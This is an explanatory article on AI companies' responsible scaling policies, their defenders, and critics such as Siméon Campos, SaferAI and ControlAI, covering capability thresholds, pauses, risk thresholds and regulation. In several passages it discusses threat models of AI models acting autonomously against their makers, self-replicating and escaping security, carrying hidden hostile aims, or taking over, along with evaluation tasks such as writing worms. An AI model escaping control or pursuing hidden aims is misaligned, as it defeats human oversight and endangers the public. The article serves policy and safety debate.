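# AI safety critics of responsible scaling policies and their reliance on later government action

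## What responsible scaling policies are and what their authors expected from governments

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy in which an AI company states which capabilities in its models would require stronger safeguards, or a pause, before it scales them further. Scaling means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power and data. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September of that year. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

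The designers of RSPs said that a company's promise could not replace law. They expected binding regulation to be necessary and hoped the policies would help bring it about. Some of the sharpest objections came from people who shared their fear of a catastrophe. These critics asked what would happen if the law came late or was weak and companies had kept scaling in the meantime. One of them, Siméon Campos, also thought the policies themselves were bad risk management.

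### From test to pause

Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company was concerned that people might misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or that a model might act on its own against its makers' intentions, copying itself and gathering resources.

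Anthropic loosely modeled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) grade models by how dangerous they are, and each level requires its own safeguards. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 along with its rivals' models, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge that was too unreliable to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low level of autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It admitted that this amounted to "building the airplane while flying it", but promised to write a definition before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

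Each step up the scale has an if-then commitment: if a model shows capability X, the company will not proceed without safeguard Y. The "if" is a capability threshold, a test result or ability that triggers the stronger safeguards. It describes what a model can do, not how likely harm is. The "then" requires the company to have containment measures ready before it continues training such a model, and deployment measures ready before anyone uses it, including Anthropic's own staff.

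Suppose that early in 2024 Anthropic starts to train a successor to Claude 2, using sixteen times the effective compute. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power the training would have taken without any improvement in method, so it counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) Anthropic had promised to test after every fourfold increase, in the middle of a training run if necessary, and at least every three months. At the fourfold mark, evaluators give the partly trained model tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours. The sample tasks in the 2023 policy included building a counterfeit of Anthropic's API that steals customers' access keys, and writing a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. The model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half of the tasks triggers the policy's alarm. In this example the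 model passes three of the five sample tasks, which is enough to trigger it.

If the ASL-3 containment measures already exist, Anthropic applies them and continues training. If they don't, a criminal gang could still plausibly steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anthropic then stops training, and its staff assess how dangerous the model is. If they conclude that the test was too cautious, they write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If they find that the model has already exceeded ASL-3, they lock down the weights while the chief executive and the head of security consider deleting them. In this example, they find that the model is close to ASL-3 but not beyond it, so training stays paused until the company has finished the security work and defined ASL-4 and the tests for it.

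Months later the run resumes and finishes. Before release, the model must pass a second test with all its safeguards on. World-class experts spend what Anthropic expected to be many dozens of hours per subject trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and they must fail. The earlier test deliberately disregarded safeguards because someone who stole the model could remove its trained refusals for less than 1% of what the training had cost.

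Anthropic aimed for its tests to raise an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which real danger begins. The testing interval allows effective compute to grow fourfold between tests, so a model that just misses the alarm at one test would reach only two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, which would still catch it in time. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires tests that can identify the one-sixth point. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not yet confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had instead relied on observation and rough forecasts, and judged the added risk minimal.

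The pause was the part of the policy that drew most attention. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. There was one explicit way out, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent; the company could then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. (In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether.)

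Within weeks, readers on the forum LessWrong were arguing about whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause. One objected that the ASL-3 security measures were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so no discovery about a model could really force it to stop. A defender replied that the point was to require the measures before the model, but granted that this was a relatively weak commitment as a scaling pause. In every branch of the example above, Anthropic runs the test, reads the result and decides whether the alarm was false. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. No outsider could compel a pause, and external audits appeared only in a sketch of what ASL-4 might involve.

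### A first step and a prototype

In the founding text, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR called the policies a first step that safety-minded companies could take by themselves. It expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and did not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". Some of the firmness of this wording is a response to critics. METR edited the paragraph on 26 October 2023, a month after first publishing the text, because readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation.

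METR hoped responsible scaling policies would give companies practice, because nobody yet knew which tests a law should require, how often to require them, or which protections should go with which abilities. Companies could find out faster than legislatures. METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticize these policies, and that governments would end up with tried procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. It expected outsiders to seek stricter standards than companies had set for themselves. In the longer term, it envisioned rules ranging from industry standards and third-party audits to national law and international enforcement.

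METR also addressed the case in which careful companies slow down and careless ones do not. It allowed a company to write some flexibility into its policy. If rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk, and the company had exhausted its other options, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action", it might in some scenarios continue scaling. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. Even this exception relied on governments, because the company would need them to make everyone stop.

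In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive told governments that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want Anthropic's policy copied into law, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He expected companies to refine the general idea while governments turned the best elements into testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. He gave no deadline for this and did not say what Anthropic would do if it never happened.

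Anthropic (2026) later gave a fuller account of the plan. When it reached a capability threshold, the company would install its own safeguards and use the evidence from its tests to persuade other companies and governments to require the same. Some safeguards at the higher levels, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic had hoped to be coordinating with governments worldwide by then. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and pitch the idea and later joined Anthropic, described similar aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had hoped that company practice would serve as a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". Both accounts date from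 the day Anthropic loosened its policy, which may have influenced how they describe the original aims. Still, they are broadly consistent with the 2023 documents, which mostly left implicit that the upper half of the scheme could not work without governments.

### The case for going ahead with them

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, made the most careful argument that the policies would make regulation easier to achieve. He thought voluntary action was not enough because some companies would never join, oversight would be poor, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would choose for themselves. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once. But he argued that a published policy shows legislators what is already feasible, gives critics something specific to criticize, and lends respectability to the idea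 that serious precautions may be necessary. In the settings where he had argued for RSPs, he thought the likely alternative was less action. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had believed that RSPs made regulation harder.

Christiano also estimated that a very good RSP, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous ability would probably appear before any catastrophe, and that a policy with realistic requirements would then lead developers to manage the danger or stop. One commenter found the figure wild, arguing that most of the variation in how AI turns out comes from how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend (the alignment problem), and that a pause of a few years would do little to change that. Christiano answered that very good policies would impose a much longer pause if alignment proved very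 hard. He added that in speaking of a tenfold reduction he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", with export controls against countries that stayed out. The commenter then raised their own estimate of the reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

Given this clarification, the tenfold figure assumes that governments have already done the hardest work, so it does not estimate what companies can achieve through promises. Christiano made the more modest claim that the voluntary policies of 2023 "meaningfully reduce risk" by making protective work urgent and a pause more likely.

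Karnofsky started from a position fairly close to the critics'. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current course. He would have preferred an immediate, regulated worldwide pause that covered new chips and algorithms as well as larger models. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.) But he doubted that campaigning for such a pause would achieve it. He thought it might instead produce a partial pause, either a ban in some countries that sent researchers to others, or a ban on large training runs that left chips and algorithms free to improve, so that progress leapt ahead when the ban ended.

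He considered RSPs a "robustly good compromise" because people who disagreed about the danger could all agree to them. Someone who thinks the risks are far-fetched loses little by promising to stop if they turn out to be real. He thought broad agreement that some conditions would justify a pause was extremely valuable, and that the conditions could be tightened later. He also addressed the worry that governments might settle for the companies' rules. He argued that legislators will treat anything the industry backs as a minimum if there is political support for going further, and that without such support, an industry standard that includes a conditional pause is a major gain.

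Karnofsky's argument is good if political support is either present or absent, but it doesn't cover a third case. One reader replied that support may be brief, and that a government wanting something to show its voters might use that time to adopt whatever the companies had ready.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, went further and called RSPs "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and can ask for that condition to go into an RSP. Without such a condition, they are asking for a stop, which he sympathised with but did not yet think realistic. He argued that companies will accept strict rules for models they have not built, because they give up future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought governments are good at forcing the reckless 20% of an industry to comply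 once the other 80% has committed.

Hubinger hoped that companies would first commit to stop at certain capabilities, and that governments would then see the system working and turn it into binding law. In this sequence, by the time models might be able to seize control from people, researchers would be able to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims, and the law would forbid further scaling of any model that failed the inspection. He offered this as one possible path to success among others and said he was very worried about failure at any of the steps. Companies could take only the first step themselves. The second was a prediction about what legislatures would do, and the third was a prediction about a science that did not yet exist.

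### Needing a law and waiting for one

Much of this debate conflates two claims. The first is that AI development needs binding regulation. METR, Amodei, Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all accepted this in 2023, as did their critics, so quoting the designers' disclaimers does little to settle the debate. The two sides disagree about the second claim, that companies with a good RSP may keep scaling until regulation arrives.

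Christiano explicitly defended the second claim. He thought the current level of risk was low enough for companies or countries to continue if they had a sufficiently good plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk. A commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's testing method agreed that this was defensible for any single company or country, but did not think it sensible for the world as a whole. The commenter guessed there was perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that better tooling and further training would overcome key limitations of existing models, and thought that someone in charge of the whole world would not be scaling them up at those odds.

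The critics accepted the first claim and rejected the second, which is a consistent position. They thought that because a law was needed, companies should stop until there was one. The defenders' case for continuing holds only if the tests give warning early enough and the state acts before models reach the levels at which, by Anthropic's own later account, a company can probably no longer supply the safeguards by itself.

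## Siméon Campos's case that the policies are bad risk management

Siméon Campos doubted that the tests would warn of the right dangers or that states would act in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared RSPs with risk management in other dangerous industries and expected them to do more harm than good unless companies changed them. The essay first appeared in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Campos had spent some months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars.

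Campos put the burden of proof on AI companies. He described risk management as demonstrating that risks are below an acceptable level, so by his standard a company that doesn't understand its system well enough to do this has already failed. Engineers can put an upper limit on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe because they know how reactors work and how they break, but nobody could do the same for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Some people answered that AI's failures had so far been minor. Campos replied by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that equipment behaving in ways its designers did not expect is a warning, even if nothing terrible has happened yet. Campos saw a similar warning in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users after months of testing.

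### Six steps and an ISO standard

Campos wrote that most industries follow some version of the same risk management procedure. An organization first sets the risk it will accept, as a likelihood and a severity. It then lists the threats as completely as it can and assesses how likely and how severe each one is. Next it treats the risks, changing the project until each falls within the limit. For an AI system, treatment could include more oversight, a narrower range of uses, or no internet access. The organization monitors the risks while the project runs and reports them to the people who bear them.

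The first step is important because, without a limit, nobody can tell when a risk has been treated enough. Campos thought the capability tests in RSPs were useful for monitoring, but he objected to companies using them in place of a risk assessment.

He then compared METR's outline of an RSP with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines for risk management. METR wanted a developer to name the observations that would indicate further scaling was unsafe. Under ISO 31000, an organization should specify how much risk it may take and how it will measure likelihood and consequences, then judge its protections against those criteria. Campos illustrated the difference with Anthropic's security measures for ASL-3, which left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal a model. He knew of nobody working on RSPs who denied this. Since Anthropic had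 set no limit, nobody could say whether that chance was acceptable. He found the two approaches closest on accountability, although ISO encourages reporting to the people at risk, and Anthropic planned to publish only after deployment.

Campos argued that RSPs fell short of even the ISO standard, which he also had a low opinion of. He wrote that most people in European standardization considered the standard weak, and that risk experts from the medical device industry considered it extremely weak.

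ISO 31000 has another weakness that Campos did not discuss. Its list of possible risk treatments, which he reproduced, includes "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity". A company could therefore follow the standard and still take risks with other people's lives, if its own criteria allowed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also draws its vocabulary from ISO, deliberately excludes treatments that do not reduce harm. Campos's argument needs a similar restriction and a risk limit that people outside the company would accept.

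### What "unlikely" leaves open

Campos put three failures at the top of his list, beginning with the lack of risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a harm of a given severity that someone will accept, for example a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. RSPs had only capability thresholds. One of METR's examples was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing a biological weapon as specialists with PhDs were without AI. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them. It might be, but METR had not said how much harm it expected at either level or how much it would tolerate.

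Anthropic's policy had the same gap. The company wrote that an ASL-3 model would not itself pose a risk of escaping by self-replication, because it was "unlikely" to overcome even simple security measures and "unlikely" to survive in the outside world. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below 1 in 1,000, and called 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high.

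A model has to clear both hurdles to escape. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of escape is 1 in 100 if "unlikely" means 1 in 10, and 1 in a million if it means 1 in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to break out is probably also better at surviving outside. In the extreme case, any model that clears one hurdle clears the other, and the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's wording is therefore compatible with any chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million.

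The vagueness also makes it hard to hold a company to account afterward. Suppose developers train ten such models and one escapes. The probability of at least one escape was about 65% if each model had a 1 in 10 chance of escaping, about 10% if the chance was 1 in 100, and about 1% if it was 1 in 1,000. A company that had committed to 1 in 1,000 would therefore have to explain its bad estimate, but one that had only written "unlikely" could blame bad luck.

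Campos's second complaint was that RSPs included no systematic search for risks. He observed that nuclear accidents tend to surprise the people running the plants, and that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible. An RSP's tests cover the dangers its writers have already imagined. He thought the tests missed, for instance, dangers that arise when several capabilities interact.

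Campos had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, assuming that people got no better at measuring capabilities. He reported estimates above 1%, and as high as 5%. At 5% a year, the chance of extinction within five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). At 1% a year, it is about 5%.

For comparison, Campos cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that a reactor design have a theoretical core-damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. This is 0.01% a year, one five-hundredth of his highest estimate for AI, 5%. According to the figures he quoted, US utilities wanted no more than once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieved about once in a million. Core damage can ruin a reactor without hurting anyone outside the plant, while extinction kills everyone, so if 5% was even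 roughly right, the disparity is much greater than a factor of 500.

But there is little reason to trust the 5% figure. Campos did not say how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them, and the acquaintances of someone worried about AI are likely to be more worried than most people. He asked informally and did not present the results as a survey. Nuclear engineers reach their figures by tracing the sequences of failures that could damage a core, and nobody had done comparable work for an ASL-3 model.

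Experience would not quickly show whether a risk estimate was right either, since even if the risk were 5% a year, humanity would most likely survive the next five years. Campos knew of the same problem in the history of nuclear power. In the 1970s there had been too few accidents to calculate a failure rate, so people could believe what they liked. He argued that an industry becomes more careful by repeatedly trying to estimate its risks. This is a good reason to start, though the first estimates may be far too high or far too low.

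### The white knight clause

Campos's third objection was to what he called the white knight clause, a provision like METR's exception that lets a company take more risk because less careful rivals would otherwise lead. Campos agreed that some companies were safer than others, but he could not think of one that would consider itself the bad guy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say they had to spread AI widely to stop power from concentrating. If every company can invoke the clause against the others, the policies no longer hold any of them back.

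METR's version required a company to disclose that it was taking more risk, but Campos thought this would deter hardly anyone. He argued that a government "sufficiently asleep" to need a company as its white knight was unlikely to respond to such an announcement.

This objection is harder to meet than the other two, because better measurement would not remove it. A company could estimate its own risk carefully, set it against a guess about a rival's, and carry on. Campos's answer was that a company should not be the one to decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for everybody. He did not say what a careful company should do if it stopped and a reckless one was about to overtake it, which was the case METR had in mind. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, restricted to an extreme emergency. (The problem has persisted: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*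 (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.)

### The passage on governments

Most of Campos's essay is about whether RSPs are adequate. His argument about how they would affect the law takes up only a few sentences near the end of a section on overselling.

In that section he complained that defenders answered criticism of the actual policies by pointing to better ones that companies might adopt later. He asked for an example of any industry in which ambition had risen like this within five years. He said aviation had become much safer, but over decades and "crashes after crashes". One possible reply is that a single company can revise its own policy much faster than an industry can revise its standards. Anthropic did so, issuing a second version in October 2024 and a further revision the following March. But when researchers at SaferAI, an organization Campos founded,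 later compared successive versions of companies' policies, they found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

Given the companies' record, Campos did not expect them to adopt ambitious RSPs unless governments intervened. He expected them to lobby for weak ones by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or their country's position in an international race. Policymakers would probably agree, because weak RSPs appeared to involve no trade-off between capabilities and safety and would be hard to tell from strong ones. The missing risk thresholds add to this difficulty, because a legislator can see the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe but could easily miss the difference between two definitions of ASL-3.

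Campos would have welcomed a law based on an extremely ambitious RSP. He opposed enacting a weaker one, mainly because he thought governments would not have time to correct it before the risks rose. He wrote that the case for RSPs assumed governments could do so, and that nobody had given evidence that this was realistic.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who found the essay very frustrating, replied on the forum within about an hour and a half. He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient and did not think anyone's position depended on denying it. He thought the real disagreement was over their effect on regulation, to which Campos had given "one small throwaway paragraph". Hubinger still thought that enacting RSPs now would make better laws easier to pass later. He thought Campos disagreed because Campos expected AI to advance extremely fast, which Hubinger considered unlikely. As AI became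 more important to the economy, Hubinger expected that "new policy windows will keep arising in rapid succession", giving many chances to improve the rules before it was too late.

Hubinger correctly identified the crux, but he overstated how fast Campos has to assume AI will progress. Campos only has to assume that dangerous models will arrive before a legislature can pass a first law and then fix it. If the first law takes two years and the fix another three, he has to assume they will arrive within five years. Someone could expect that without expecting AI to leap ahead in a matter of months.

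Hubinger's argument depends on progress being slow enough for several rounds of legislation. It also depends on legislators using those rounds to tighten the rules, while companies that already comply with the old rules argue that those are sufficient. The economic growth that he expected to open policy windows would also make those companies richer and better able to lobby.

One weakness in Campos's argument is that if there is too little time to repair a weak law, there may also be too little time to write a strong one, especially one that relies on risk estimates nobody yet knows how to make. He suggested saving some time by building on existing risk management standards and keeping the parts of RSPs that would make those standards more specific, such as METR's safety margins and its work on how particular threats might unfold.

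### The remedies and SaferAI

Campos wanted companies to start by renaming the policies. He argued that calling a policy "responsible scaling" presumes the scaling is safe before anyone has tested whether it is, and he proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He added that if the annual risk of catastrophe really was 1%, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name.

He also wanted every policy to begin with a warning that the company had written it alone and in the middle of a race, that it could not show the measures to be sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as law. METR strengthened its own disclaimer along these lines the next day. Campos proposed that each company also write a second document setting out the measures it thought would be sufficient. The company could promise to follow it if all its large rivals did the same, enforcement was reliable,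 and the government permitted the agreement under antitrust law. A company making this promise would have to do little until the others joined. Anthropic later adopted something like the two-part form, and its July 2026 policy opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety.

His third remedy was an independent estimate of the risk. A body with no conflict of interest would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate, among other things, the annual chance that each of five named states, including China and Russia, would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance that someone would then use it to build biological weapons. If, to use invented figures, the annual chance of theft were 10% and the chance of a catastrophic attack after a theft were 1%, the annual risk from this route alone would be 1 in 1,000. The panel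 would publish its method but might keep the answers about theft private.

Campos pursued much of this program through SaferAI, a French nonprofit. He was still running it in August 2025, when Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, described its work for governments and companies. (An OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, now lists him as its founder and a board member.)

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the organization's fullest alternative to RSPs. A developer using it first sets a risk tolerance, the level below which it must keep risk. The developer then works out how effective its safeguards must be at each level of capability to stay below that level. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the annual chance of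 $500 million in damage below 1%. If it cannot, it must stop development. This is still an if-then commitment, but it includes a stated reason for setting the capability threshold at 60%.

Campos and colleagues conceded in a footnote that such quantitative links were still hard to establish, so the 2023 essay's central demand remained partly a research problem. A numerical threshold can also be lenient. Another of their illustrations allows up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They argued that regulators should in principle set the threshold through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Until then, they argued, companies should set and publish their own thresholds.

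SaferAI also began rating companies. Chow's *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (2024) reported the first results, from zero out of five for Elon Musk's xAI to 2.2 for Anthropic. Campos told TIME that the ratings would "fill a hole" while governments were not doing assessments themselves. A second round followed in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that there were now 65 criteria.

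*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then presented SaferAI's detailed scores for twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk threshold, and none scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warned could let the whole industry lower its standards together. All three of Campos's complaints from 2023 reappear in the results.

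This is not independent confirmation, because SaferAI derived the criteria from its own framework and Campos co-wrote the paper. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They scored the written policies and could not tell whether companies did more or less in practice. Their comparison between companies is more persuasive. A company that adopted the best provision already in use in the industry for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard cannot explain all the low scores. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the one that replaced it in February 2026.

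SaferAI has also worked on the rules themselves. Its head of standardization supports work on a European risk management standard meant to accompany the EU's AI Act, according to the OECD profile *James Gealy*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that SaferAI representatives attended a November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen of the committee responsible for the standard, as members of national delegations.

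Campos said in August 2025 that the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, had largely improved on SaferAI's framework. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the code requires companies to decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable. This is the first step of the procedure that Campos had accused RSPs of leaving out, although companies still choose the levels themselves.

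## ControlAI's and MIRI's campaigns for binding limits and an international halt

While Campos tried to get companies and standards bodies to measure risk properly, two other groups asked governments to stop the most dangerous work. ControlAI, a British campaign group, began by attacking RSPs by name and now drafts legislation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, worked on the alignment problem for about two decades before concluding that researchers were very unlikely to solve it in time. It now campaigns for an international halt, meaning an enforced agreement between governments to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

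### The campaign at Bletchley

ControlAI formed in October 2023, in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. It wrote in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that the major AI companies had united behind RSPs, which it thought would let them scale "without limits or guardrails". ControlAI had close links with Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Its website at first named nobody, then listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was also behind the campaign. Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* that Leahy, one of about 100 people invited to the summit, believed heads of government were about to agree to a style of regulation that would leave companies free to develop "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

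ControlAI hired a truck to circle Parliament Square with the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" on the back. A screen showed Paul Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. An employee of Christiano's research center took this as an attack on Christiano. Others thought the video quoted him fairly, though one worried that passers-by would assume he agreed with the slogan, when he had helped invent the policies it condemned. ControlAI also ran a poll with YouGov in which 60% of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023).

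ControlAI says the campaign made AI a front-page topic in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies (even the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked), and kept any such endorsement out of the summit's communiqué. It also credits the campaign with a speech in which Sunak recognized AI as a major extinction risk.

The claim about the communiqué is literally true. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, never mentions scaling or scaling policies. But its signatories encouraged developers to be open about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", which is a fair description of an RSP. The British technology secretary also chaired a summit roundtable on how to scale responsibly. According to the UK government's notes from the roundtables, *AI Safety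 Summit 2023* (2023), companies were making "significant progress" on scaling policies and needed to improve them within months. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants pushed developers to publish more of them.

It is harder to tell whether ControlAI had anything to do with the omission. Its list includes no earlier draft to compare, and no date or transcript for when Sunak refused to say the words. TNW (2023) quoted Sunak's speech as placing a complete loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", which is more guarded than ControlAI's summary of what he said.

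The summit gave some support to the campaign's larger point. The roundtable notes describe company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for regulation, and the group discussing loss of control thought that even a pause in some aspects of frontier development might be suitable. Several participants wanted to put voluntary commitments into law "in due course". Sunak, who had earlier warned against a rush to regulate, indicated at the end that binding rules would probably be necessary in the future, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. All of this was compatible with what METR and Amodei had been asking for, since nobody set a date for binding rules or asked the companies to wait.

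### The accusation of lying

Leahy blamed safety researchers as well as companies. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he and Gabriel Alfour, a colleague at Conjecture, criticized an argument they kept hearing from people in the field. These people thought it would be best to stop progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, but considered a stop infeasible. They concluded that they should argue for something feasible and keep quiet about the stop so that politicians would listen. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every statement is true, because it predictably leaves the listener with a false belief.

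RSPs were their newest example. Suppose fifty researchers would each prefer a stop to an RSP, and an RSP to nothing, but only three mention the stop in public. A politician who hears fifty endorsements of RSPs and three calls for a stop will reasonably conclude that most experts think companies can scale safely under an RSP. Leahy and Gabe said this was happening to them, and that people they lobbied told them they were a minority voice and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that METR had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground".

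The accusation doesn't fit the best-known defenders of RSPs very well. Karnofsky wrote publicly, a few days after Leahy and Gabe's essay appeared, that he would prefer a worldwide pause. Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest, disagreed with them but replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

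Comments further down support the accusation better. One commenter had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, and guessed that many of them spoke to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because the subject sounded respectable, even though an AI takeover worried them more. The commenter didn't consider this lying, but thought it would be sad if almost everyone in a position to warn the government chose not to. The commenter also admitted to not being closely involved, and thought the policy people might be right about what would discredit them. Another reader compared the situation to climate change, where they said scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth had hurt the cause.

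Alfour was not persuaded by the defense that leaving something out is not a lie, and he called such replies disappointing in *On Lies and Liars*.

### From scaling policies to superintelligence

ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in the first half of 2024, then returned to extinction risk and stopped arguing about RSPs in particular. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, which it says began in March 2025, staff brief lawmakers one at a time on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined, and ask them to take a public position. The group also gives citizens tools for writing to their representatives. The plan puts the 2023 essay's advice into practice. Miotti, now ControlAI's chief executive, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words".

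By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters in British legislatures, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved parliaments and assemblies. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of the 650 members of parliament (MPs) had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes the support to more than 160 meetings, which ControlAI obtained almost entirely by writing to strangers. The same analysis estimates that over 10,000 emails from UK subscribers to the group's mailing list brought in only five to ten supporters. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, still put the total at "over 125" shortly before he introduced a bill for the group in September 2026.

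ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the legislators signed, is milder than what ControlAI wants. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Amodei could have agreed with that call for regulation in 2023. The number of signatures therefore shows how many legislators take the danger seriously and want a law, but little about how many would vote for a ban.

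ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. The bill's prohibition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent human authorities.

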